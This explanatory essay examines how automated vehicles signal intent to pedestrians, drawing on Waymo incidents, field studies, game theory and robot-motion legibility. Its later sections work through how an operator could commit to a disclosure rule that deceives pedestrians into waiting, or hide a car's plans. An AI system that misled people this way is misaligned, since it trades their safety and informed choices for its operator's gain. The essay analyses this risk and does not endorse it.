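# Signalling and hidden intent between autonomous machines and people: when disclosure helps and when it misleads

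## What an automated machine knows that the people near it do not

An automated vehicle is a car, shuttle or delivery robot that a computer drives. In several US cities such vehicles now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers often cannot tell what the computer will do next. This is an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to an encounter has information relevant to the outcome that the other lacks. The asymmetry can be reduced by signals, which are anything observable that changes what an observer should believe about a hidden fact, whether or not anyone meant it to. Both early braking and a lamp on the car's roof are signals in this sense.

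A pedestrian is waiting at a crossing without traffic lights. A car with an empty driver's seat is three or four seconds away. The car's controller (the software that picks the next manoeuvre) has already planned either to slow down and let her cross or to carry on. She doesn't know which, but she has to decide whether to step off the kerb.

### Four hidden facts

She would most like to know the car's intent, meaning the manoeuvre the controller currently plans, such as yielding or going first. (The word does not imply that the car is conscious.) Three other facts also affect her decision. She may not know the car's type, a lasting property such as being automated or always yielding to people. She does not know whether its sensors have detected her, or how reliably it carries out its plans. A controller can plan to stop and drop the plan a moment later, or brake too late on a wet road.

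People rarely separate the four, probably because a nod from a careful human driver seems to settle them all at once. A machine's signal can settle one without settling the others.

Waymo displays icons on the roof domes of its robotaxis to tell pedestrians that the car is yielding (Waymo, 2024). A pedestrian who reads the icon correctly learns the car's intent, but not whether it is yielding to her or to another pedestrian a few steps ahead, or how often cars that show the icon complete the stop.

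A driver may recognise another car as self-driving and still have no idea whether it is about to go. Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction who has filmed self-driving cars in the United States, describes the trouble they have at four-way junctions in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026). Human drivers work out between them who arrived first. The self-driving car stops and waits for a very long time, then sometimes starts at the same moment as another car and stops again.

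Many people do not notice when a car appears to be driving itself. Lee and Domeyer, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, review two experiments in which a hidden driver made an ordinary car look driverless. In one, by Harkin and colleagues, 18.7% of pedestrians and cyclists identified the vehicle as automated. In the other, by Berge and colleagues, 30% of cyclists noticed that the driver was missing, and 98% did once the experimenters prompted them.

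Researchers at the University of Nottingham drove a Nissan Leaf with a concealed driver around their campus and tried out messages on a strip of LEDs, including "I have seen you" and "I am giving way", according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Ghost driver reveals what visual cues from autonomous cars may prove most*. The first message discloses that the car has detected a pedestrian but not what it intends to do, since it may still go first.

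Streetsblog cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which Waymo's robotaxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. A pedestrian needs figures like this for calibrated trust, which means relying on a machine as much as its reliability warrants. But crash rates only roughly indicate how faithfully a car follows its plan, and a fleet-wide average doesn't show whether a particular car has detected her or plans to stop.

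### The machine has to guess as well

The pedestrian, in turn, knows whether she means to cross, while the controller has to infer it from how she stands and moves. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo says its cars consider "signals of pedestrian intent" such as forward motion, along with the speed and proximity of other vehicles. Slashdot was summarising a column by Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post, who tested the robotaxis by taking one step into a marked crosswalk in San Francisco and waiting. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that more than a dozen drove on.

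Fowler's test is harsh, because a man who takes one step and halts looks much like a man waiting for a friend. Fowler answers that California law requires the car to stop for anyone in the crosswalk. From the kerb, though, he could not tell whether the cars had failed to detect him or had detected him and classed him as not crossing.

Gestures are harder to interpret than steps, and the ones that matter most come from people with authority, because a police officer's hand signal can override a traffic light. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects publicly documented incidents in which automated vehicles dealt badly with such people. In 2022 San Francisco police pulled over an automated car that was driving at night without headlights. After the officer walked away, it moved forward briefly, then stopped again with its hazard lights on. An officer watching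 that cannot tell whether the car is escaping or parking, so the car and the officer each had trouble reading the other. In an incident from a 2024 hearing, another car "drove away from police officers during a vehicle stop". In Austin in 2026 a robotaxi stalled in the roadway near a fatal shooting and blocked an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered it out of the way by hand.

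Several of these cars were doing what their designers wanted. When a controller cannot continue safely, the standard fallback is a "minimal risk condition", in which the car slows, pulls over if it can, stops and puts on its hazard lights. That lowers the chance of a collision, but people nearby still have to interpret the stop. Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University, who has filmed self-driving shuttle buses from on board for long periods, argues in the Stockholm University article that human interaction has no "time-out mode". A pedestrian may be unable to tell a car that has stopped because its software is uncertain from one that has stopped for her.

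Tandon and colleagues sort their incidents into failures of perception, planning and control, but this sorting is an outsider's inference from news reports, hearings and other public records. Their collection also does not show how often such incidents happen per mile or per emergency.

A month later, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) raised the problem in a letter to developers of driverless systems. The letter, dated 8 July, described "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that it had documented vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He called the failing a functional insufficiency and refused to class such scenes as rare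 "edge cases". He also announced meetings with developers by the end of the month. Streetsblog reports that later in July the agency said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles.

Morrison names no company and gives no count in his letter. The cues he lists are all objects or conditions of the scene, not hand gestures. The letter is therefore good evidence that driverless cars miss things any human driver should notice, but it doesn't show whether they miss a police officer's wave. The incidents in Tandon and colleagues' survey are still a better source on that question, though they are thin evidence.

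### What went with the driver

A human driver can look at a pedestrian, nod, or wave her across, but a driverless car has no one to do this. The loss sounds serious given official advice such as the 2015 California driver handbook, which told pedestrians to make eye contact with approaching drivers to be sure of being seen.

*Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) examined how much people relied on such cues. On weekdays in November and December 2017, observers stood at six sites in Leeds, Athens and Munich, on roads with a posted limit of 50 km/h. One observer watched a pedestrian who was about to cross in front of an approaching vehicle, another watched the driver, and together they recorded movements, glances, gestures and vehicle signals. Of 989 observations, 701 were interactions in which the pedestrian and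 the vehicle approached the same space at about the same time.

No drivers honked, and two flashed their headlights. About 4% of drivers and about 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture, although 89% of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle. A third researcher questioned 144 pedestrians just after they had crossed. They relied mainly on the vehicle's speed and distance, and about half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver.

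Lee and colleagues suggest that automated vehicles may have little need of explicit signals on roads like these, but their observers could not measure eye contact, the cue that matters most for judging whether pedestrians need to see the driver's face. They dropped the category "clearly made eye contact" after a pilot because nobody could establish it with certainty from the pavement. Eye contact therefore appears only in the questionnaire, where 27% said they had used it to show that they meant to cross. Data on hand gestures are also missing for about a third of the drivers. The researchers add that people may communicate more on slower streets and in deadlocks, where somebody has to give way first.

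Lee and Domeyer report that a newer American study (Pipkorn and colleagues, 2025) found drivers and pedestrians exchanging cues in both directions in 60% of their encounters, usually near the start. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because the study analysed movement and gaze as well as waving. People on the road appear to coordinate often, but seldom by gesturing.

If roughly 19 in 20 pedestrians make no hand signal, the machine's controller has little besides their gait, position and head movements to predict what they will do.

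### From a fake driverless car to real ones

All the drivers in Lee and colleagues' study were human. Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues at Stanford had earlier studied what pedestrians do when a car seems to have no driver. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), they hid the driver in a costume that looked like an empty car seat, made from wire mesh, papier-mâché and an ordinary seat cover. The driver saw out through dark fabric and steered by the bottom of the wheel. The car was a Volkswagen e-Golf with stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car" and sensors mounted on the outside as props.

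Over three days in the winter of 2015, a coordinator with a radio timed the car's approach so that it met people just as they were about to cross. Cameras recorded 67 of them, 49 at a crosswalk and 18 at a traffic circle used mostly by cyclists. The team interviewed 30 afterwards. Of those, 24 had noticed that there was no driver, and 26 believed that the car was driving itself.

Nearly everyone crossed as usual. Only two of the 67 clearly walked around the car to avoid passing in front of it, both on the second day, when the team had the driver approach faster, brake later and start forward briefly after a full stop. One participant who met this behaviour read intent into it, recalling that "while I was trying to cross it intended to start, so I stopped". The empty seat had not bothered this person much, but the car's movement became a problem when it stopped matching any plan that a pedestrian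 could guess.

Rothenbücher and colleagues suggested that designers might not need special signals for most pedestrians. Their evidence is limited, because they studied 67 people at a Silicon Valley campus and had no comparison group that met the same car with its driver in view. *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020), a later field study of 130 people in the Netherlands, used the same disguise and found that pedestrians changed their behaviour.

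People in several American cities now meet real driverless cars on their way to work, so the Stanford experiment and the European counts describe an earlier situation. For *It's just another car driving* (2025), Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed 52 US residents who regularly encounter these cars. The most common reactions were extra caution, letting the car pass, and waving or gawking at it. Some people took advantage of the cars by cutting them off or crossing recklessly in front. Interviewees mentioned eye contact more often than any other cue, and in some cases people had sought it from a car with no operator inside. These are recollections, some of them from members of an online forum for self-driving enthusiasts, so they are better evidence of what people look for than of how often they find it. They fit one of the Stanford team's conclusions, that pedestrians still like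 some sign that they have been seen.

Pedestrians who have learned how the cars behave can also find that the behaviour has changed. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Marc Schreiber describes walking through a crosswalk in front of a Waymo that began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front end. This surprised him, and he guessed that the company had made the programming more aggressive. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the newspaper that the company had indeed been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, saw the same tendency when a Waymo crept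 forward before a person had finished crossing.

Schreiber was surprised by the car's type as much as by its intent. He had thought of Waymos as strict about traffic law, and a software update changed that without changing how they looked. Human driving habits also change, but not across a whole city in the same week.

### The channels available to a machine

With no face behind the windscreen, designers have five main ways to give people outside the vehicle something to go on.

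- Motion is a signal whether or not anyone designs it as one, since a car that slows early gives a pedestrian reason to expect that it will yield.
- An external display, or eHMI (short for external human-machine interface), is a light, text, symbol or sound on the outside of a vehicle that informs people around it about its state or intent; Waymo's dome icons are an example.
- Marker lamps are blue-green lamps which show that an automated driving system is in control, and they carry no information about the next manoeuvre.
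- Projections use a laser or other light to put the message on the road surface, where a pedestrian is about to walk.
- Sound can reach people who are looking elsewhere or cannot see the car at all.

Motion is the only one of these signals that is part of the manoeuvre itself. A car can show a lamp, an icon or a projected stripe while doing something that doesn't match the message, so a pedestrian who understands the message still needs a reason to believe it.

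## When a signal can be believed

A pedestrian can sensibly act on a "yielding" display that is sometimes wrong, as long as the errors are rare enough given the harm a mistake would do her. It also matters whether the company that programmed the car gains anything by misleading her.

### How reliable a display has to be

In a constructed example, waiting is worth 0 to the pedestrian, a safe crossing is worth 1, and a collision is worth −L. The car yields with probability p. Its display appears with probability h when the car is going to yield and with probability f when it is not. For simplicity, we assume that a car that does not yield always hits her if she crosses.

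Before she sees anything, the odds that the car will yield are p/(1 − p). Seeing the display multiplies those odds by h/f, according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Crossing pays on average only if the new odds are better than L to 1:

[p/(1 − p)] × [h/f] > L

Suppose a safe crossing is worth +1 and a collision −99, so L = 99. If 80% of cars yield and 95% of those show the display, crossing when it appears is worthwhile only if f, the share of non-yielding cars that also show it, is below about 3.8%. At f = 1%, a pedestrian who sees the display can be 99.7% sure that the car will yield, and crossing is worth about +0.74 on average. At f = 10%, she can still be 97% sure, but crossing is worth about −1.56, so she should wait.

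An L of 99 is surely too low for a serious injury, since she gains only a few seconds by crossing. If L is 9,999, f has to be below about 0.04%, or one false display in roughly 2,600 encounters with cars that do not yield.

The hit rate h matters much less to whether she should believe the display. Raising h from 95% to 100% moves the first limit only from 3.8% to 4.0%. A low h mostly wastes her time, because some cars that would have stopped don't show the display. The share of cars that yield on her street matters more than h. Where only half of them yield, the same display needs an f below about 1%.

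The absence of a display is also informative. When f = 1%, it lowers the chance that the car will yield from 80% to about 17%.

The example leaves out that some cars that plan to go could still brake in time, which lowers the effective L, and that a pedestrian also watches the car's speed. The bigger difficulty is that she knows neither h nor f. False displays can come from a sensor error, a plan that changes after the display comes on, or a deliberate lie. The first two are engineering problems. Whether to expect lies depends on what the operator (the company that programs and runs the car) would gain from them.

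### Whether the operator gains from a lie

Switching on an icon takes almost no effort and doesn't commit the car to anything. Economists call a message like this cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such messages can still be useful. The listener's response to them affects both sides.

In one example, a firm has to put a new employee, Sally, in either a demanding job or an easy one, and only she knows her ability. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie and the firm can take her word. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody can monitor her performance, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the firm learns nothing from her claim.

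Game theorists call these outcomes equilibria, meaning that neither side would gain by changing only its own behaviour. In a separating equilibrium, senders with different hidden facts send different signals, so the receiver can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, they all send the same signal. In an uninformative or "babbling" equilibrium, the messages may vary, but they are unrelated to the hidden fact and the receiver ignores them.

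Cheap talk always has a babbling equilibrium, in which the speaker has no reason to make sense because nobody listens, and nobody listens because the messages carry no information. Farrell and Rabin think this outcome is absurd when the two sides share a language and the speaker has nothing to gain from lying. Their argument works for a car that displays the word "yielding" to someone who reads English. It is weaker for a pulsing strip of light that a pedestrian has never seen before, because the light could continue to mean nothing to her even if every operator were honest.

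Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for statements about what the speaker will do. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. It is self-committing if the listener's belief gives the speaker a reason to follow through.

A pedestrian has two reasons to believe a car that signals "I will yield". First, the car's operator wants her to step out only if the car is already slowing for her, because the sooner she crosses, the sooner the car can leave. If the car is about to drive through, her stepping out would lead to an emergency stop at best. Second, once she has started to cross, stopping is the best thing the car can do.

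"I will not yield" fails the first test. The operator wants the pedestrian to believe the message and stay on the kerb even if the car would stop for her, because the car then avoids a stop. The car would show the message whether or not it was going to yield, so she learns nothing from it. The message does pass the second test, because if she believes it and waits, the operator prefers the car to drive on.

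Farrell and Rabin discuss a message with these properties, taken from the game theorist Robert Aumann. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose between hunting stag and hunting rabbits. They get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they choose differently, the rabbit hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. Aumann therefore concluded that "I plan to hunt stag" is not credible. Farrell and Rabin find this argument forceful but suspect that talking would still help the hunters.

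Farrell and Rabin's optimism about the hunters probably doesn't carry over to the road. Both hunters do best at the same outcome, but when a pedestrian and a car would each do better by going first, their best outcomes differ. Farrell and Rabin also remark that people lie less than game theory predicts, but a controller won't be more truthful than the theory predicts unless someone programs it to be.

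The case for "I will yield" also has a gap, because the saving that tempts an operator to bluff is also a reason not to reveal a willingness to stop. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) gives the general result that every equilibrium is uninformative if the sender always wants the same action from the receiver. The yield message can therefore be informative only if some operators want the pedestrian to cross. Some will, because an operator whose car has already braked for her gains nothing by keeping it there. But a selfish operator might show the message late or not at all, so the theory gives the pedestrian more reason to believe the message when she sees it than to expect it.

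Signals can also fail when both sides send them. In Farrell and Rabin's version of a familiar game, Pat and Chris want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. If each announces a different plan, the messages cancel out and they end up in a "sidewalk shuffle". Farrell and Rabin cite experiments by Cooper and colleagues in which two-way communication coordinated players much less well than one-way communication. A similar problem arises when a pedestrian waves a car through while the car displays "yielding".

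### When interests only partly agree

Operators and pedestrians often agree about some things and differ about others. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much cheap talk can convey in such cases. In their model, a sender knows a number and a receiver acts on what she infers about it. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the number lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, found incorrect statements in the proof and supplied a correct version, so the theorem still holds.

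An example shows why vagueness helps. A car displays a countdown to the moment it will reach a crossing, where a pedestrian can't judge its distance in the dark. The true time is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 seconds. The operator wants her to leave one second more margin than she would choose herself, so it wants her to think the car is a second nearer than it is. Too much margin is as bad for the operator as too little, because a pedestrian who waits far too long is also a nuisance.

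An exact countdown can't stay credible when the operator has a reason to shorten it. If the person reading it knows that the operator takes a second off, she adds it back, so the operator takes off two.

A cruder display can be believed if it shows only "soon" for less than 7 seconds and "later" for 7 to 10. She will take "soon" as 3.5 seconds on average and "later" as 8.5. When the car is 8 seconds away, the operator wants her to think 7. That is closer to 8.5 than to 3.5, so "soon" would exaggerate too much and the operator does better to show "later", which is true. When the car is 6 seconds away, the operator wants her to think 5. That is closer to 3.5, so the operator does better to show "soon", which is also true.

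As interests diverge, fewer distinct messages can be honest. If the operator wanted 2.5 seconds or more of extra margin, even this two-word display would convey no information. Designers might reasonably conclude that a precise-looking number deserves more suspicion than a rough category, unless something other than good will ensures that it is reported truthfully.

### Making false signals expensive

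Cost is one thing that can keep a signal honest. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who can't tell which applicants are worth 1 to the firm and which are worth 2. Applicants can buy education, which in this model doesn't improve their work. An amount y costs the weaker applicants y and the stronger ones y/2, because the stronger ones find studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everybody else.

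Weaker applicants skip the education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and stronger applicants get it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2, and the employer then sorts the applicants perfectly.

Education works as a signal because the pay rise is worth 1 to everyone, but the education costs strong workers less than 1 and weak workers more than 1. Similarly, for any costly signal to work, it must cost a truthful sender at most the gain from being believed, and a false sender at least that much.

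A lamp doesn't meet this condition by itself, because the car can switch it on just as easily whatever it does next. Spence makes the same point about education, which could never convey useful information in equilibrium if it cost both groups the same. Early braking is more believable, because a car that is going to stop anyway loses little by it.

A penalty could also make a false signal cost more than a true one. Suppose that avoiding a stop is worth 10 cents to an operator and that auditors catch one bluff in a thousand. A fine of $100 per caught bluff would make the expected cost of bluffing equal to the gain, and a higher fine would make bluffing lose money on average. Operators of truthful cars would pay nothing unless auditors fined them by mistake.

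Even a small penalty for misreporting may help. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, extended Crawford and Sobel's model with a channel in which misreporting is penalised. He found that as the penalty becomes small, babbling, in which messages convey no information, does not survive unless it was the only equilibrium when talk carried no penalty. This result concerns which equilibrium people settle into, so it is less reassuring about a claim such as "I will not yield", where babbling may be the only equilibrium without a penalty.

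Spence showed that costly signals can leave both strong and weak applicants worse off. Suppose half the applicants are weak and y* is 1.5. The strong end up with 1.25 after paying for their education, and the weak get 1. If nobody could signal, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. Raising y* makes the strong spend more on education without sorting applicants any better.

The model also has pooling equilibria. In one of them, every applicant gets the same education because the employer expects it, and the employer learns nothing from it. Similarly, if every automated car flashed a light at every crossing, each operator would have to pay for the light, but it wouldn't help pedestrians tell whether a particular car was going to stop.

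### Drivers who can hide a lane change

A group at the University of Leeds has applied similar ideas to traffic in two sets of simulations, both of a car trying to change lanes in front of another.

*Modelling Implicit and Explicit Communication Between Road Users* (Bitar, Solernou Crusat and Watling, 2024) models a car trying to join a lane in front of another car. The car already in the lane moves first and either makes room or closes the gap. The joining car then joins or waits. It knows that 75% of drivers are attentive and 60% are cooperative, but it doesn't know which kind the other driver is. An uncooperative driver who is cut off tailgates the joining car.

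Each car acts to maximise its own score, which falls with harsh acceleration, small gaps and lost speed or time. The best possible score is 0, and a crash subtracts 250. Signalling does not affect the score. An attentive driver makes eye contact 90% of the time and a distracted one 5%. Among attentive drivers who make room, 80% of the cooperative ones and 20% of the uncooperative ones give a friendly signal. The joining car updates its estimates by Bayes' rule.

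Bitar and colleagues ran 30,000 encounters for each condition. Communication improved the average payoff of both cars, whether or not they knew each other's preferences and limits. When they didn't, the lane car's average rose from −1.154 to −1.017 and the joining car's from −0.967 to −0.827. In this "blind" version, near misses rose from 63 to 74 while crashes fell from 14 to 9. The researchers suggest that communication encouraged calculated risks and discouraged catastrophic ones, but the runs produced too few crashes to establish this.

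They conclude that cooperative communication can emerge from selfish motives. Their model supports a narrower conclusion, because the drivers in it do not choose their signals; the programmers fixed the probability of each one in advance. The model therefore can't show that drivers gain by choosing to signal honestly, only that both sides would benefit if signals were that honest. A friendly gesture four times as common among cooperative drivers as among uncooperative ones is also weak evidence by the standards of the crossing example. With L at 99 and 80% of cars yielding, a pedestrian needs a display about 25 times as common among cars that yield as among cars that don't.

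In a later paper, *To Signal or Not to Signal?* (Bitar and colleagues, 2026), the joining car can choose whether to indicate before it starts to change lanes. If it indicates, the lane car can make room or block it. If it moves without warning, the lane car can no longer block it and can only follow, tailgate or, if the driver is distracted, carry on regardless. The joining car can still abort.

The team compared this with encounters in which nobody communicated and with others in which the joining car always announced its plan. Each condition had 300,000 simulated encounters. These are the average payoffs, with 0 again the best possible:

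| | No communication | Joining car always signals | Joining car may hide its plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane car, preferences known | −0.751 | −0.724 | −0.758 |
| Joining car, preferences known | −0.511 | −0.492 | −0.403 |
| Lane car, blind | −1.059 | −0.952 | −0.809 |
| Joining car, blind | −0.761 | −0.654 | −0.435 |

The joining car gains from being able to hide its plan, whether or not the two cars know each other's preferences. The lane car loses slightly when they do and gains when they don't. The joining car still chose to signal in 38% of encounters, partly because forcing its way in can go wrong. When it started to force the move and then gave up, its average payoff was about 2.6 times worse than when it indicated and waited.

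Surprise manoeuvres also made the simulated road safer. In the blind version, 0.43% of encounters ended in a near miss when signalling was compulsory, compared with 0.19% when it was optional, and crashes fell from 0.04% to 0.01%. Bitar and colleagues attribute this to a first-mover advantage, in which a bold first move makes the other driver give way.

But much of that result comes from the rules of the game. The worst encounters were those in which the lane car blocked and the other car joined anyway, and the rules don't let the lane car block an unannounced move. On a real road, a driver startled by such a move might brake too hard, accelerate or swerve. The better results in the optional-signalling condition also can't all come from secrecy, because that condition let the joining car look for eye contact before choosing its first move and gave it the chance to abort.

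Bitar and colleagues also did not derive equilibria as Spence or Crawford and Sobel did. Each simulated car works out its own best move from assumptions about the other, and the researchers report averages. Lane drivers in the model never learn that silent cars tend to barge in, so they don't start closing gaps early in response. The model is decent evidence that hiding a plan can benefit the car that hides it, at least until other drivers adapt. Its safety figures are much weaker evidence about pedestrians, who are unprotected in a collision and cannot close gaps as drivers can. The researchers distinguish declining to signal from sending misleading information, and say that intentional deception by automated vehicles would be a problem for regulators and public trust.

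### Fleets that follow one rule

In all these models, the sender decides what to do in each encounter. A robotaxi company's engineers instead write a rule for when the display comes on, and every car with that software follows it at every crossing. A defender of displays could therefore object that the worry about cheap talk is misplaced, because a fleet has a reputation to lose and inspectors can examine its software.

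Spence's paper lends this some support. It studies senders who appear in the market too seldom to build a reputation for honesty, and Spence wrote that signalling costs take the place of reputation for them. A company whose cars meet the same pedestrians every week can build such a reputation, so it might give up a few seconds at one crossing to keep people's trust at later ones.

A sender can be bound to a rule without being candid, however. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses a sender who commits in advance to a rule for disclosing information. In the usual version, the sender can commit to any distribution of messages for each state of the world (Kamenica, 2019). The receiver knows the rule and knows that the sender will stick to it.

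In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth, and a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. Without further evidence, the judge would acquit. The prosecutor's best plan is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminating result then makes the probability of guilt one half, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants, although only 30% are guilty. Her verdicts are right 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone.

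An operator could do something similar at a crossing. Suppose 99.5% of cars on a street would stop for a pedestrian who stepped out, and L is again 99. With no display, crossing is worth +0.5 on average, so she crosses. The operator would prefer her to wait, so it publishes a rule under which its cars show "I will not yield" whenever they won't stop, and in just under half of the cases in which they would.

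The display now appears in about half of all encounters, and in 99% of those the car would have stopped. She should still wait when she sees it, because a 1% chance of a collision is the most she can accept. Commitment has made the display worth obeying, but on average she does no better than she did without it, while the operator avoids about half its stops.

Reputation would not obviously stop cars from bluffing. When a bluff works, the pedestrian stays on the kerb and the car drives past, so she never finds out that it would have stopped. Spence noticed the same problem in his model of the job market, where an employer's mistaken belief can last indefinitely if nobody does anything that would disprove it.

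False yield displays are easier to see because the car visibly fails to stop. But if 20% of cars do not yield and L is 9,999, she can tolerate at most about one false display in 13,000 encounters. At that rate, a pedestrian who met ten of these cars a day would see one roughly every three and a half years. She can therefore learn from her own experience that a display is very unreliable, but she cannot learn whether a fairly reliable one is reliable enough.

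Auditors with the operator's logs could do better. To be 95% confident that f is below the limit of about 0.04%, they would need about 7,900 independent encounters in which the car did not yield, with no false displays. A large fleet could collect that many. The logs would also have to record what the controller was planning, because otherwise the auditors could not detect the bluffs.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a line of research that assumes senders can withhold information but cannot lie, because the receiver can verify what they disclose. In a model by Titova, a sender with verifiable evidence does as well in his preferred equilibrium as he would if he could commit in advance. This is encouraging for auditable software, but the sender in that equilibrium still wins approval in some cases where the receiver would refuse if she knew everything. An audit can establish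 that a fleet follows its rule, but someone still has to judge whether the rule is good.

Companies also change their software. Frechette (2017) presented a game in which the degree of commitment varies. The sender chooses a rule, which the receiver sees. The sender then learns the colour of a ball and may secretly revise the message. With probability ρ the message follows the original rule, and otherwise it follows the revision. Commitment therefore ranges from none at ρ = 0 to complete at ρ = 1.

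A fleet is probably somewhere in between. Suppose one car in twenty runs a version whose display shows "yielding" whenever the car does not stop, and the rest never make this mistake. Then f is 5%, which is above the limit of 3.8% even with L at only 99. The pedestrian can't see which version a car is running, as with the update that made Waymo's cars more assertive.

A fleet cannot make "I will not yield" credible by building a reputation for never stopping after showing the message, because everyone knows its cars have to brake for a person in the road. At most, an operator can honestly commit to a narrower message, such as "I cannot stop in time", shown only when speed and distance make it true. An auditor could check that against the logs, but would have to start again with new logs if an update changed the car's braking or its display rule.

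## Motion as a signal of intent

A pedestrian at the kerb can see how a car moves but not its operator's logs. The most explicit theory of what she can infer from that movement comes from work on robot arms.

### Predictable and legible motion

A robot arm reaches for one of two bottles that stand close together. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish two qualities of the arm's motion that can conflict. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently.

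When a robot reaches straight for one of two bottles, its motion is predictable, but for the first half of the movement it looks much the same whichever bottle the robot is reaching for. If the hand swings out to the right, a person watching soon realises that it is going for the right-hand bottle, although she would not have expected that route.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out the mathematics. Their observer expects the robot to move efficiently, and she considers a path exponentially less likely the more it costs. Let C be the cost of a path, such as its length, and let V(X→G) be the lowest possible cost of getting from point X to goal G. Once the hand has moved from its start S to a point Q, the probability she assigns to goal G is proportional to

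P(G) × exp(−[C(path so far) + V(Q→G) − V(S→G)])

P(G) is the probability she gave that goal before the hand moved. The square bracket holds the extra cost of reaching G by this route instead of the cheapest one. A path's legibility is the average probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

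The weight f(t) can be T − t, where T is the duration of the movement.

In a constructed example, a robot's hand starts 50 cm from each of two bottles, which are 20 cm apart. The observer initially considers the robot equally likely to be reaching for either one, and each 5 cm of unnecessary path divides a bottle's likelihood of being the target by e. The hand moves straight towards the green bottle, on the right. Halfway there, it is 25 cm from the green bottle and 28.7 cm from the red one. Reaching the red bottle by this route would take 3.7 cm more than necessary, while the route to the green bottle is as short as possible. The odds on green are therefore e^(3.7/5), or about 2.1 to 1.

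Now suppose that by half-time the hand has swung out 15 cm further to the right. By this route, reaching green takes 8.1 cm more than the direct path, and reaching red takes 20.4 cm more. The difference of 12.3 cm makes the odds on green about 12 to 1. These are the probabilities she gives the green bottle at four moments, with the legibility score they produce:

| | Start | Quarter-time | Half-time | Three-quarter time | Legibility |
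|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight reach | 50% | 57% | 68% | 85% | 0.59 |
| Hand swings out | 50% | 73% | 92% | 95% | 0.70 |

The distance the hand has already covered cancels out because it is the same whichever bottle the hand is heading for. The observer's inference depends entirely on the 12.3 cm, which is how much more distance the detour would add for a hand that was really going for red. The model therefore includes the costly-signal condition, since it treats a movement as evidence for a goal to the extent that the movement would be wasteful on the way to another one.

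The cancellation also means that the formula doesn't penalise a wild detour, which is equally strange for both goals. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that, for a cost based on squared speed, a planner that maximises legibility can swing the hand out without limit. They therefore cap the total cost of the path at a value β and call the region below the cap a "trust region".

### How observers interpreted the robots

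Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Wrong answers scored zero, and right answers scored more the earlier they came. Legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The advantage was statistically significant but small, since path type accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores.

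Other participants imagined the path they expected, then rated how well the video matched it. The straight path matched better for the dot and the human arm, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the bottle, they got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other bottle. Using the model requires knowing what observers consider efficient, and they may not agree about an unfamiliar machine.

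Another experiment, with 297 usable responses, tested the cap. Legibility rose as β increased to 40 and then levelled off. Dragan and Srinivasa had expected it to fall at high values, but it didn't fall significantly even at 320. However, many people at that setting either answered almost at once or waited until the end, so the researchers showed 90 others only the first half of the movement. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident about the goal than those who saw the path capped at 40, and more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither bottle. (The printed p-value for the difference in confidence, 0.45, doesn't fit the test statistic and is probably a misprint.) Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, also report that confidence dropped significantly outside the trust region.

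These methods also assume an observer who can see everything the robot does. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, by Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, drops that assumption because a person watches from one place, and her angle affects what she perceives. A pedestrian at a kerb sees an approaching car from an especially awkward angle, almost head-on.

### The same formula used to deceive

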